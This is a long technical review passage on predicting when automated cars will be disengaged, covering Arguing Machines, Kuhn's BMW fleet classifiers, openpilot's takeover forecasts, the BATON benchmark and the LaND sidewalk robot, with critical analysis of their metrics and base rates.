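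Unlike disengagement labels, these labels do not depend on how nervous a safety driver is, and they include errors that a supervisor might never notice. But they do not indicate whether anyone would have needed to intervene, so a model that predicts imitation errors well could still predict takeovers poorly.

### A second network beside Autopilot

Fridman, Jenik and Reimer (*Arguing Machines*, 2017) started from real disengagements but used them mainly for testing. They ran a second steering network alongside Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, and treated strong disagreement between the two as a sign of trouble. The method requires no access to Autopilot's software. The published version (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) reported the same result for driving and added an experiment with photographs.

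The second network is a CNN with five convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones. It outputs a single steering angle. Fridman and colleagues tried five ways of preparing the camera images and found that differences between successive images worked best. If $F_t$ is the current video frame, the network's input is

$$I_t = \{F_{t-20}-F_{t-30},\; F_{t-10}-F_{t-20},\; F_t-F_{t-10}\}.$$

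At 30 frames per second, this covers one second in three steps. Subtraction leaves only what has changed, such as the position of the lane markings. A single colour image gave the largest steering errors of the five.

The training data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas. Most of it was nearly straight, so a network trained on all of it could have done well by hardly steering. Fridman and colleagues therefore balanced the data across steering angles between −10° and 10°, which left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation.

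Because Autopilot was steering in those recordings, the second network learned to imitate Autopilot's normal lane keeping. Fridman and colleagues call the second system in their framework independently trained, but here it was trained on the steering of the system it was supposed to check. If Autopilot regularly drives too close to the edge in a certain kind of bend, the second network will tend to do the same, and the two will agree. Disagreement is more likely to reveal moments when the car steers differently from how Autopilot usually does.

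In the experiment with photographs, Fridman and colleagues gave the same 50,000 images to two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and assumed that a human would correctly label the 23.3% on which their top answers differed. This reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the human had labeled the same number of randomly chosen images. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, but it identified only 57.6% of ResNet-50's errors. In the other 42.4%, both networks gave the same wrong answer.

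For driving, the comparison takes one second. Fridman and colleagues cut off each steering angle at −10° and 10° and divide it by 10, so that it lies between −1 and 1. They then add up the differences over 30 frames. They do not specify whether the differences keep their signs; with absolute values, the disagreement score is

$$D_t = \sum_{i=0}^{29} |a_{t-i}-b_{t-i}|,$$

where $a$ is the scaled angle of the car's steering and $b$ that of the second network. The system warns when the score exceeds 10. A steady gap of about 3.3° for a full second is enough to reach that threshold. Cutting off the angles also means that large disagreements can disappear. If the car steers at 12° and the second network at 40°, both count as 10° and the score stays at zero.

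### What the 90.4% means

Fridman and colleagues tested the disagreement score on 6,500 disengagements, including driver takeovers and cases in which Autopilot switched itself off. They assumed that a human could handle the scene better in every case because of problems such as poor lane markings, complicated merges or changing light. That assumption is doubtful, because many of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's later collection were part of turns, stops and lane changes.

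In the 2019 abstract, Fridman and colleagues claim that the system can predict 90.4% of disengagements "that were labeled by human as challenging". In the introduction, they add that annotators considered these disengagements "tricky". But they describe no such labelling in the methods section and refer only to the full set of 6,500. In the 2017 version, they report the same 90.4% for transfers of control in general and do not mention annotators. Unless they left a labelling step out of the paper, the result applies to all disengagements, whatever their cause.

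The 90.4% figure is 100% minus the average of two error rates, not the share of disengagements that the system caught. The researchers sampled equal numbers of one-second windows from periods around disengagements and from other driving. They then measured the share of disengagement windows that the system missed and its false positive rate. The average of the two was lowest, at 9.6%, with a threshold of 10. The researchers plot how the two rates trade off but do not report them separately in the text. The false positive rate at that threshold could be anywhere from zero to 19.2%.

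If both error rates were 9.6%, the warnings would be too frequent for everyday use. Assuming that all 6,500 disengagements occurred during the 420 hours, there was one about every four minutes, so the last five seconds before each disengagement made up about 2.1% of the driving. At this base rate, only about 17% of the one-second warnings would be correct. That is eight times better than warning at random, but the driver would still see more than five minutes of false warnings per hour.

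The timing of the windows is a bigger problem. Each disengagement period runs from five seconds before the disengagement to one second after it, so a human may already be steering in the final second. According to the equipment description, the steering signal labelled "Tesla" could come from either Autopilot or the human. If the driver turned the wheel sharply, that would therefore count as disagreement between the two machines.

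This last second alone cannot explain the result, because it makes up only about a sixth of each period. Even if the system flagged all of it, an overall miss rate of 9.6% means that it still flagged about 88% of the windows before the disengagement. But Wang and Zhou found that drivers often begin to act before the system registers a takeover, so earlier windows could also contain human steering. Results for each second before the disengagement would show how much warning the system gives. Without them, it remains possible that the 90.4% comes mostly from the final second or two.

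Kuhn later described the work as predicting disengagements five seconds in advance with 90% accuracy. The test does not support that description, because a warning half a second before the disengagement counts as much as one five seconds before. Fridman and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best result on the published curve, but this probably inflated the result only slightly, because they had only one number to adjust and the data included 6,500 disengagements.

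Fridman and colleagues also built the system into a Tesla Model S, with a dashboard camera, a small computer and a large screen over the centre of the dashboard. The screen displayed both steering angles and a warning when they disagreed strongly. The delay from camera to screen was less than 0.2 seconds. In a demonstration during the evening rush hour, the system appeared to warn the driver of several difficult situations. They did not count the warnings or the missed disengagements, so the drive shows only that the system can run in real time.

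### What later researchers kept

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) measures error against a recorded steering angle with a 5° threshold, as Hecker and colleagues did, but leaves out speed. Its failure predictor is trained to output the size of the steering error in the current frame. Instead of camera images, the predictor takes *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the driving network's output. The predictor is not black-box, because these maps come from inside the driving network.

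They faced the same shortage of errors that led Hecker and colleagues to divide their data into three, so they generated the saliency maps with a deliberately undertrained driving network, which makes more mistakes. However, some of these may be mistakes that a fully trained network would no longer make.

At steering angles up to 30°, the predictor detected 42% of failures with saliency maps and 18% with camera images. Between 30° and 60°, the figures were 56% and 51%, and between 60° and 90°, it detected 68% with either input. The 68% applies only to the sharpest turns, although Kuhn cites it as the share of safety-critical deviations detected. Mohseni and colleagues call these detection rates "safety gained" and suggest that they compare well with the earlier work. However, a detection rate cannot be compared with Hecker and colleagues' safety gain, and Mohseni and colleagues report no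 false-alarm rate. Their driving network also had no route information and did poorly at intersections, so the problem with the labels remained.

Kuhn describes a study in which Huang and colleagues built two predictors of a car's path, a neural network and a simple physical model, and trained another network to predict when both would depart from the human driver's path. Two seconds ahead, this network predicted 66% of the cases in which both made large errors. Counting only cases where both predictors are wrong should exclude some errors peculiar to one of them, but an unexpected turn by the driver could still make both wrong.

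Disagreement also proved useful without a second driving system. According to Kuhn, Ramanagopal and colleagues looked for inconsistencies between a system that detects objects and one that tracks them over time, and between the two cameras of a stereo pair. A car that already has these components needs little else to make the comparison. This avoids one of Kuhn's main objections to *Arguing Machines*, that someone must design and train a second driving system that works well. Even then, he points out, nothing guarantees that the two systems will differ noticeably when one is about to fail.

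Kuhn built his own predictors on the same idea of learning from a system's past errors to predict failures. He replaced Hecker and colleagues' imitation errors with recorded disengagements, so that a harmless difference from a human driver no longer counted as a failure by itself. He kept Fridman and colleagues' difference images but dropped the second steering network and spaced the frames one second apart to cover three seconds instead of one. He reports that even a classifier using only vehicle state outperformed the earlier methods.

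## Classifiers trained on BMW's test-drive disengagements

Researchers need a fleet with thousands of disengagements to learn from real ones, and Kuhn had access to BMW's. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues Markus Hofbauer, Goran Petrovic and Eckehard Steinbach used the fleet's recordings to build failure predictors. Three papers describe parts of the work, and Kuhn's thesis compares four predictors.

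Kuhn calls the method *introspection*, a term from Daftry and colleagues. They recorded a drone flying through a forest and trained a classifier to separate flights that ended in a crash from flights that did not. When the drone rejected camera input with a high predicted failure probability, it could fly on its own for much longer. The name is slightly misleading, since Kuhn's predictors are black-box.

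### The recordings

BMW's development cars drove for six months on city streets and motorways near Munich, in snow, rain, fog and sunshine. Kuhn found 2,549 disengagements in the recordings and kept the ten seconds before each one. He added an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second clips of uneventful driving, for a total of just over 14 hours.

According to MfgRobots' *TUM AI System Predicts Self‑Driving Car Failures Up to 7 Seconds Early*, a trade article with an interview with Steinbach, BMW evaluated the method on 14 hours of driving with around 2,500 interventions. The 14 hours are the combined length of selected clips, half of which lead up to a disengagement, so the implied rate of one intervention every 20 seconds overstates how often the fleet needed a human. The thesis does not give the total driving time, so the real base rate is unknown.

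Kuhn cuts each clip of 100 time steps into 71 three-second samples that start a tenth of a second apart. Every sample gets its clip's label, so a sample that ends seven seconds before a disengagement counts as a failure, just like one that ends at the disengagement. This produces about 362,000 heavily overlapping samples from only 5,098 clips.

He used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. He reports 255 test clips of each kind, so he apparently divided whole clips, which prevents nearly identical samples from appearing in both training and testing. However, he does not mention keeping drives, days or places apart. If the cars passed the same construction site every day and disengaged there five times, about four of those clips would be in the training data, and the fifth could be in the test data. A classifier could get the fifth clip right by recognising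 the site. This would still be useful to BMW on the same roads, but the test score would overstate how well the classifier works in another town.

The uneventful clips raise a similar problem. In one passage, Kuhn describes taking them from "recordings without disengagements". If he means entire drives without a disengagement, the two kinds of clips could also differ in route, weather or vehicle. Even if he took both kinds from the same drives, many random clips show easy driving, so part of a classifier's score can come from distinguishing an open road from a busy crossing.

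### Predicting from vehicle state

The simplest predictor uses five measurements: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and turning rate. A three-second sample contains 150 numbers. Two LSTM layers with 40 units each process the sample forwards and backwards, which is possible because all three seconds have already been recorded. Three more layers turn the result into one score for failure and one for success, and a softmax converts these into a failure probability. The network has only about 20,000 parameters and takes 3.8 milliseconds per prediction.

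It makes ten predictions a second, and a bump in the road can briefly change any of them. Kuhn therefore averages the most recent predictions:

$$\bar P_t = \frac{1}{\min(t,H)}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(t,H)} P_{t+1-k}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the raw probability from the $t$-th prediction in a clip, and $H$ is 30, so the average covers up to three seconds. All four predictors use this smoothing, which removes outliers but delays warnings. If a car cuts in and the raw probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the full 30-prediction average takes 1.3 seconds to pass 0.5. The predictor reacts faster at the start of a test clip than it would in the middle of a long drive, because it has few earlier predictions to average.

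With smoothing, the state predictor has an average accuracy of 78.2% and an AUC of 0.846. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct between the third second of each clip and its end. The clips are split equally between failures and successes, so guessing would score 50%. Kuhn considers a missed failure more dangerous than a false alarm and therefore lowers the warning threshold from 0.5 to 0.45. The predictor then catches 80.0% of failures. If accuracy stays at 78.2%, the false positive rate must be about 24%.

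He chose three-second samples after trying five lengths:

| Sample length | Accuracy | AUC |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 s | 69.5% | 0.757 |
| 2 s | 70.1% | 0.766 |
| 3 s | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| 4 s | 73.3% | 0.792 |
| 5 s | 74.2% | 0.801 |

The peak at three seconds is suspicious because there is no obvious reason why a third second should add eight percentage points and a fourth should remove five. Kuhn trained the network once for each length and seems to have compared the lengths on the test clips, so he may have picked a lucky run. But when he later retrained the three-second version on a slightly larger dataset, it reached 78.8%, which suggests that luck was not the main reason for its score.

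The state predictor in the thesis is just over 75% accurate seven seconds ahead, which is lower than the first published result. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used three months of drives and reported over 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead. That earlier version also used the number of objects the car had detected, a rough measure of how busy the scene is. The drop could come from losing that input or from the thesis's larger and more varied set of drives.

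### Predicting from camera images

The second predictor uses the front camera. Processing 30 full images for every prediction would be slow, so Kuhn uses only the current image and those from one, two and three seconds earlier. Like Fridman and colleagues, he gives the network difference images. He converts the four images to greyscale and subtracts each from the next. The three differences become the red, green and blue channels of a single image, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels.

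In this picture, a car that cuts in from the right appears as a bright or dark patch, while open road and sky mostly cancel out. A car that stays at the same distance ahead also mostly cancels out, because it occupies the same pixels in every image. The predictor may therefore have trouble detecting that the BMW has been following another car too closely for several seconds.

Kuhn had around 4,000 training clips, which is few for a network with millions of parameters, so he started from four standard CNNs already trained on ImageNet photographs. He retrained only their later layers, since the earlier ones detect edges and simple shapes, which are much the same in any picture. He also rotated, shifted and cropped the training images at random to keep the networks from memorising them.

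| Network | Retrained layers | Parameters | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MobileNetV2 | 20 of 53 | 3.5 million | 81.0% | 0.887 |
| AlexNet | 5 of 8 | 61.0 million | 83.5% | 0.905 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 of 18 | 11.7 million | 82.3% | 0.906 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 of 50 | 25.6 million | 83.6% | 0.917 |

All four networks did better than the state predictor, so the advantage comes from the images, not from one network design. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, is only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, a difference of less than one test clip. Kuhn chose ResNet-50 for his remaining experiments. It takes about 60 milliseconds per prediction, which is 15 times as long as the state predictor takes but still allows ten predictions a second.

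### Predicting from planned paths

BMW's driving policy plans the car's path for the next three seconds as 30 points, a tenth of a second apart, and makes a new plan ten times a second. If the car keeps to its plan, successive plans lie almost on top of each other. In one of Kuhn's recordings, the car planned to move into the left lane but stayed in the right one. The next plans curved more and more sharply to complete the lane change. Finally, the car planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

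The third predictor receives 30 successive plans, or 1,800 numbers. Its structure is similar to the state predictor's, but its two LSTM layers have 100 units each, and it has about 200,000 parameters. It needs only 5.9 milliseconds.

Because the recorder stores the plans in world coordinates, Kuhn rotates them so that the car always faces the same way at the end of a sample. Otherwise the network might learn that cars heading north disengage more often. He mentions moving the plans to a common starting point for his plots, but not for training. Without that step, the network could also learn where disengagements happen.

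Some of the original recordings contained no plans, so he added another month of driving and obtained 2,624 disengagements. On this dataset, the path predictor has an accuracy of 79.6% and an AUC of 0.872, compared with 78.8% and 0.852 for the retrained state predictor. The difference in accuracy is only about four of the roughly 525 test clips. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2021) reports a gain of more than 3% in the ROC analysis, while the thesis gives 2%.

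The path predictor is better until three seconds before the disengagement, and the state predictor is slightly better after that. This fits the idea that plans change before the car's motion does.

Kuhn also tested whether a plan's length and how sharply it bends would be enough to predict disengagements. With these two features, a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, reached an AUC of 0.719. An LSTM given the same features over three seconds reached 0.779. These crude properties therefore hold much of the information, but the plan's full points add a good deal more.

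### Averaging the predictions

The fourth predictor is the average of the other three:

$$P_{\text{fusion}} = \frac{P_{\text{state}}+P_{\text{image}}+P_{\text{path}}}{3}.$$

This is called late fusion because the models are combined only after each has made its own prediction. Kuhn decided against training one network on all the inputs at once. He expected such a network to rely on the images, which are informative enough to classify the training data almost perfectly, and to make no use of the other inputs. With separate models, engineers can also see which input caused a warning and add a new sensor without retraining everything. He tried unequal weights, but they did not significantly improve accuracy.

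| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC | Time per prediction |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| State and paths | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| State and images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Images and paths | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Adding either of the small models to the camera model helps considerably, which means that the small models make different mistakes from the camera model. Adding both helps almost no more than adding one. The three combinations are within 0.9 percentage points of each other, a difference of fewer than five test clips.

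According to Kuhn, the combined predictor warns only if more than one model consistently gives a high failure probability. The formula does not guarantee this. If the camera model gives 0.9 and the other two give 0.35 each, the average is 0.53, and the predictor warns even though only one model gives a high probability.

### Seven seconds ahead

The best-known result comes from the first prediction in each clip, which uses only what the car recorded between ten and seven seconds before the disengagement. The combined predictor catches over 86% of these failures with a false positive rate below 15%. The camera model alone catches over 82%. Elsewhere in the thesis, Kuhn gives "over 89 %" for seven seconds ahead, but this appears to be the average over the whole clip. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) describes an earlier version without planned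 paths, which was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%. The Technical University of Munich's press release is based on this version but omits the false positive rate.

The test had about 260 failure clips, so chance alone could move the 86% by around four percentage points in either direction. It is still the most convincing of the results because it is the least likely to be affected by label leakage. The last samples in a clip run right up to the disengagement, without the gap that BATON leaves, so they may show a safety driver who is already braking. Seven seconds earlier, the driver has probably not touched the controls yet.

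The classifier does not estimate when a disengagement will happen, because every sample from the final ten seconds has the same label. The result therefore does not mean that a warning light would come on seven seconds beforehand. Kuhn did not test on driving recorded 20 or 60 seconds before a disengagement, but he found that the combined predictor's accuracy stays high throughout the failure clips. This suggests that it would often already be warning before the clip begins. Some of those early warnings would count as false alarms under a ten-second horizon.

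In the interview with MfgRobots, Steinbach says that drivers need to know they will have to take control within the next seven seconds. The tests do not support such a precise message. It would be more accurate to tell drivers that the current scene resembles those that came before earlier disengagements.

### Re-testing two rival methods

Kuhn also tried two earlier ideas on the BMW clips. For *Arguing Machines*, he trained a second steering network on the uneventful clips and used the difference between its steering and the car's as the failure score. The second network's average steering error was 1.2, close to the 1.1 of the original network, which had much more training data.

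The other method comes from Michelmore and colleagues, who trained a network to steer a car in a simulator and measured its uncertainty with dropout. Kuhn reports that when the uncertainty passed a threshold, a crash followed within five seconds 73% of the time. Kuhn replaced dropout with an ensemble of five copies of a steering network, each trained from a different random starting point, and used the variance of their steering angles as the failure score.

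| Method | Trained on disengagements | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Arguing Machines | No | 56.6% | 0.578 |
| Ensemble variance | No | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| Vehicle state | Yes | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| Camera images (ResNet-50) | Yes | 83.6% | 0.917 |

Seven seconds before a disengagement, the ensemble's accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

These differences are large, but the comparison was uneven. The state and camera predictors were trained on about 2,000 labelled disengagements of the same fleet, possibly on the same streets, while the other two methods were trained on none. Kuhn acknowledges this and points out that methods without failure labels are easier to apply to a new car. His support vector machine, whose only inputs are the length and bend of one planned path, also has a higher AUC than either of those two methods, although he tested it on the slightly larger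 dataset. The labels therefore probably matter more than the sophistication of the networks.

Both competing methods were also at a disadvantage in Munich. Fridman and colleagues designed *Arguing Machines* for Autopilot, mostly on motorways. In a city, a second network that is not given the route will disagree with the car at many ordinary turns. Kuhn also used his own, more widely spaced difference images. Fridman and colleagues added up the disagreement over a second, but Kuhn does not mention doing so.

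The ensemble had a more basic handicap because it was not driving the car. In the simulator, Michelmore and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the network that was driving, whereas the re-test measures the variance of five networks unrelated to BMW's driving software. That variance can show that a scene is unusual for the five networks, but BMW's software may still handle it well.

The failure predictor built by Hecker and colleagues also learns from failures, so retraining it on BMW's labels would have given a fairer comparison. Kuhn did not include it, which leaves it unclear whether his designs are better than other networks trained on the same records.

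The re-test raises further doubts about the original *Arguing Machines* result. The 90.4% that Fridman and colleagues reported also came from a balanced test, so it is roughly comparable with the 56.6% here. Different roads and a different car account for some of the drop. Another likely reason is that some of the original windows included human steering.

### What the balanced test hides

Half of the test clips end in a disengagement. If a predictor catches 86% of failures and has a false positive rate of 15%, about 85% of its warnings on such a test are correct. On the road, nearly all driving is uneventful, so a much smaller share of the same predictor's warnings would be correct.

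As an illustration, assume that a car disengages once every half hour and that its driving consists of independent ten-second windows. Half an hour has 180 windows, of which one precedes the disengagement and 179 do not. The predictor catches the disengagement with a probability of 0.86 and raises about $0.15 \times 179 \approx 27$ false alarms. Its precision is

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+26.85} \approx 3\%.$$

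The driver gets a false alarm about once a minute. BMW's real disengagement rate is not public, so the next table repeats the calculation for two other invented rates.

| One disengagement every | Windows | False alarms per disengagement | Precision |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 9 | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 27 | 3% |
| 5 hours | 1,800 | 270 | 0.3% |

The better the car drives, the less a warning means, unless the predictor improves too.

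Real windows are not independent, so the driver might notice fewer than 27 interruptions. Fifteen false windows in a row on a crowded street, for example, would feel like one long alarm. The count could also be higher, because the predictor updates ten times a second and has many chances to cross the threshold within a single window. The share of time spent under a false warning depends less on these details. If the random clips are typical of uneventful driving, that share is about 15%, or four and a half minutes in every half hour.

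Raising the threshold would help, but Kuhn's test is too small to measure by how much. At one disengagement per half hour, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, with no loss of detection, for half of all warnings to be correct. That rate corresponds to one false positive among the roughly 260 uneventful test clips.

A precision of 3% is still more than five times the base rate, which could be enough when a false alarm does little harm. Engineers could use the scores to decide which parts of a long recording to watch first. Kuhn suggests that the car could switch to a more cautious driving mode when the failure probability is high and check whether the probability then falls. Driving cautiously 15% of the time might be acceptable, but calling an inattentive person back to the wheel every minute would not be. The check might not work with the current predictors, because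 the state predictor's estimate of risk is higher at low speeds, so slowing down could raise it.

### Limits and later work with fleet data

Kuhn names the need for data as the main limitation. A developer must drive for months and collect many disengagements before training can begin, which smaller projects may not be able to afford. New kinds of failure are another weakness. Steinbach explains in MfgRobots that the method can learn to recognise a new type of scene after a human has intervened in one, but that handling it the first time remains difficult.

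Some disengagements may be impossible to foresee. Steinbach attributes the roughly 15% the system misses to situations that develop very quickly, such as pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars. That is plausible, but Kuhn found no clear pattern in the combined predictor's errors, and neither reports how many of the missed clips contained such situations. If most did not, better predictors could still catch them.

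Steinbach also gives weather as an example of missing information, since repeated braking may be normal when it is warm but a sign of trouble on ice. The Technical University of Munich's press release lists road conditions, weather and visibility among the recorded data, but none of these is among the five state variables. The predictor therefore has to infer them from the images, where subtraction removes much of what stays the same from one second to the next. Kuhn proposes giving future versions the car's own list of detected objects and its forecasts of how they will move. The predictor would then not have to work these out from raw images, but it would no longer be a strict black box.

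He leaves two other steps to future work: running the predictor in a car, and separating disengagements triggered by the system from those triggered by the safety driver. Without that separation, the 86% could include nearly all the system-triggered disengagements and far fewer of the driver-triggered ones.

Later researchers have used fleet records for other purposes. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) used an algorithm to group similar written descriptions from California's 2023 disengagement reports, then assigned causes to the groups by hand. This method can show a manufacturer which problems are common.

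*DRARL* (2025) is closer to the BMW work because it uses data from automated cars on public roads, in Beijing and Guangzhou, but it aims to improve the driving policy rather than predict when it will fail. The researchers recreated 200 real disengagements for testing. In half of them, the car meets a cyclist or pedestrian, and in the other half, another vehicle cuts back sharply into its lane on a street lined with parked cars. The researchers put takeovers unrelated to the driving policy, such as some caused by obstacles on the road, in a separate category.

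BMW's clips are not labeled by cause. Separating them by who ended automated control, as Kuhn suggests, would not fully replace such labels, because a safety driver may take over when the policy makes a mistake or when the road is blocked for everyone. A predictor trained on both kinds of takeover will warn of both, so an engineer who wants to repair the policy would still have to find out which warnings concern its mistakes.

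## Predictors that belong to the driving system or judge its planned actions

Engineers would learn more about the driving policy's mistakes from a warning if the predictor could also show that another manoeuvre would have been safer. Most of the predictors described so far cannot do this because they estimate $P(d \mid o)$, the probability of a disengagement $d$ given the observations $o$, which averages over the actions the policy tends to take in such a scene. A predictor that also receives a sequence of planned actions $a$ estimates $P(d \mid o, a)$, so engineers can compare its estimates for different plans in the same scene.

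The first probability is an average of the second, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

$$P(d \mid o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,P(d \mid o, a).$$

In an invented example, a delivery van blocks the lane. Waiting behind it ends in a disengagement 2% of the time, and pulling out into the opposite lane 20% of the time. If the policy pulls out on 30% of such occasions, the overall probability is 7.4%. A predictor that outputs 7.4% may be perfectly calibrated, but a planner cannot use that figure to choose between waiting and pulling out. If an update then makes the policy pull out only 5% of the time, the overall probability drops to 2.9%, and the old predictor's output is too high. The 2% and 20% figures remain correct, provided the update has not changed how well the car carries out either manoeuvre.

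Recorded drives are a poor source for these separate figures because they contain only the actions that the policy chose. A policy that always waits behind vans provides no examples of pulling out. Logs from a policy that does both can still mislead the predictor. Suppose the policy pulls out only when its radar detects no oncoming traffic, while the predictor receives only camera images in which distant cars are hard to see. In the logs, pulling out nearly always ends well, so the predictor learns that it is safe. A planner that relied on this predictor could pull out in front of an oncoming car. Statisticians call the radar reading a confounder because it affects both the choice and the outcome.

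Kuhn's planned-path classifier received the BMW's plans but no picture of the scene, and its test clips contained only plans that the BMW had made. It could recognise plans like those that had preceded disengagements, but the test could not show whether a different plan would have been safer.

### The forecast inside openpilot

Comma.ai's driver-assistance program, openpilot, predicts disengagements with the same neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. The network outputs separate probabilities that the driver will override the system with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel within 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds.

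To get a single figure for each horizon, openpilot treats the three kinds of override as independent:

$$P_i = 1-(1-P_i^{\text{brake}})(1-P_i^{\text{accelerator}})(1-P_i^{\text{steering}}).$$

Probabilities of 3%, 1% and 5% combine to 8.8%. The correct figure would be 9% if the three kinds of override never coincided, but 5% if drivers used the pedals only when they also steered. The formula therefore overstates the risk in scenes where drivers tend to brake and swerve together.

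Each $P_i$ covers all the time up to its horizon, so a high ten-second figure doesn't show when the trouble is likely to come. The risk in one two-second interval, given that no override has happened before it, is

$$r_i = \frac{P_i-P_{i-1}}{1-P_{i-1}}, \qquad P_0 = 0.$$

With invented forecasts, the calculation looks like this:

| Horizon | Cumulative probability | Interval | Risk in the interval |
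| ---: | ---: | --- | ---: |
| 2 s | 2% | 0–2 s | 2.0% |
| 4 s | 5% | 2–4 s | 3.1% |
| 6 s | 14% | 4–6 s | 9.5% |
| 8 s | 17% | 6–8 s | 3.5% |
| 10 s | 19% | 8–10 s | 2.4% |

At 50 km/h, the peak corresponds to a stretch of road about 56 to 83 metres ahead, perhaps a junction. Kuhn's classifiers could not have located this peak. The formula also reveals inconsistent forecasts. If the network gave a lower probability for eight seconds than for six, the calculated risk between six and eight seconds would be negative.

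Building the forecast into the driving network takes little extra computation, since the network has already extracted the features it needs from the images. But the plan and the forecast can miss the same things. If those features leave out a cyclist, the car will plan a path through the cyclist and the predicted probability of disengagement will stay low. A separate predictor with its own image network might do better. openpilot's forecast is also of the first kind, $P(d \mid o)$, because the network has no input for an alternative path.

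The driver sees none of these numbers. On the comma four, a windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, a ball on the screen rises and turns green as the software becomes more confident in its reading of the scene. The ball doesn't show how soon trouble will come or whether the driver should expect to brake or steer.

openpilot also uses a related forecast to control the car. Its network predicts when a human would press the accelerator or brake, and the software holds back acceleration where a human probably wouldn't accelerate, such as on the approach to a traffic light. This adjusts a single action and does not compare the risks of several.

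### Testing openpilot's forecast on real takeovers

*BATON* compared openpilot's forecasts with what drivers then did. It recovered the forecasts from the original logs of 26 of the benchmark's 565 routes, but only five of those routes are in the test split, so the scores come from 1,458 five-second windows. In 178 of these windows, a takeover followed within three seconds, but they lead up to only 30 separate takeovers.

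| Predictor | AUPRC, windows | AUPRC, whole events |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| No information (base rate) | 0.122 | not given |
| openpilot's own forecast | 0.293 | 0.101 |
| Separate tabular model | 0.771 | 0.732 |

The tabular model is XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are summary statistics for each signal in the window, such as the mean, maximum and slope.

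openpilot's forecast is clearly better than guessing on these windows, at 2.4 times the base rate. The gap to the tabular model looks damning, but it mostly reflects what each predictor can see. In this version of the task, the tabular model receives the driver's pedal and steering signals right up to the takeover, so it benefits from label leakage. openpilot's network has to work from images of the road. Even those can reveal a driver who has begun to act, since the view changes when the car slows or turns, so some of the 0.293 may come from the same source.

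The scoring method may have put openpilot at a further disadvantage. openpilot makes 20 forecasts a second, or about 100 per window, and the researchers kept the highest four-second probability among them. But a forecast made in the first second of a window covers only time within that window, while the task is to predict takeovers in the three seconds after it. If openpilot gave a high probability at an awkward junction early in the window and no takeover followed, that value would still count as a warning about those three seconds. Using only the latest forecast in each window would have been a better test.

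The mismatch between a four-second forecast and a three-second target probably matters less, because *BATON* leaves out uneventful windows if a takeover follows within two seconds after the horizon. A correct forecast of a takeover in the fourth second therefore never counts as a false alarm.

In 96% of the benchmark's transitions between manual and assisted driving, openpilot steered while the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control handled the speed, and openpilot did not control the speed on any route. If a driver braked because the car was closing too fast on a lorry, any fault lay with the cruise control. openpilot's network could predict that takeover only from recognising a scene in which people tend to brake, or from having learned how such cruise controls behave. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a policy can predict its own failures.

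The five routes may not be typical either. The tabular model scores 0.771 on them but about 0.48 on the full test split, so these takeovers were unusually easy for it to detect. With 30 takeovers, a few drivers with distinctive habits could account for much of the difference.

The paper concludes that a production system's own predictor leaves most of the task unsolved. That is correct for the task as scored, but a driver would care about how well openpilot predicts a takeover before the driver starts to act. That test had only nine windows from three takeovers, and no method did reliably better than chance on them.

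### Fleet logs as labels for driver attention

A fleet's logs can also train a model that monitors the driver instead of the road. In the release announcement *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai suggests training its driver-monitoring model, which uses the interior camera, to predict whether the driver will interact with the car in the next few seconds. This appeals to the company because, as with Kuhn's labels, nobody has to label images by hand. The logs already contain every occasion on which a driver disengaged or overrode the system.

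The company wants to know whether the driver is ready to take over, and the proposed labels only partly capture this. An attentive driver on an empty motorway and a sleeping driver both leave the controls alone, so both get the label "no interaction". Their labels differ only when something on the road requires a response. A model could get around this by comparing the driver with the scene. If 30% of drivers would step in on the road ahead, but the model estimates from cabin images a 1% chance that this driver will, the driver may not be paying attention.

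comma.ai's account is a reason to expect cheap labels in large numbers. It is not a measurement of how well the resulting model recognises an inattentive driver, and it should carry less weight than *BATON*'s small test of the road-facing forecast.

### A robot that steers away from predicted disengagements

A predictor that compares manoeuvres needs records of a system that tried different actions in similar scenes and often failed. *LaND* collected such records with a small wheeled robot on sidewalks. A person carrying a remote control followed the robot and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and turned autonomous control back on. Because the person stepped in for only these three reasons, the labels are probably closer to real failures than ordinary drivers'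 takeovers are.

The robot drove 17.4 km in six hours, averaging just under 3 km/h. Every half metre it saved a camera image, its steering command and whether it was disengaged, which gave 34,800 data points. It drove poorly for much of this time, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres on average. By comparison, BMW's fleet recorded 2,549 disengagements in six months.

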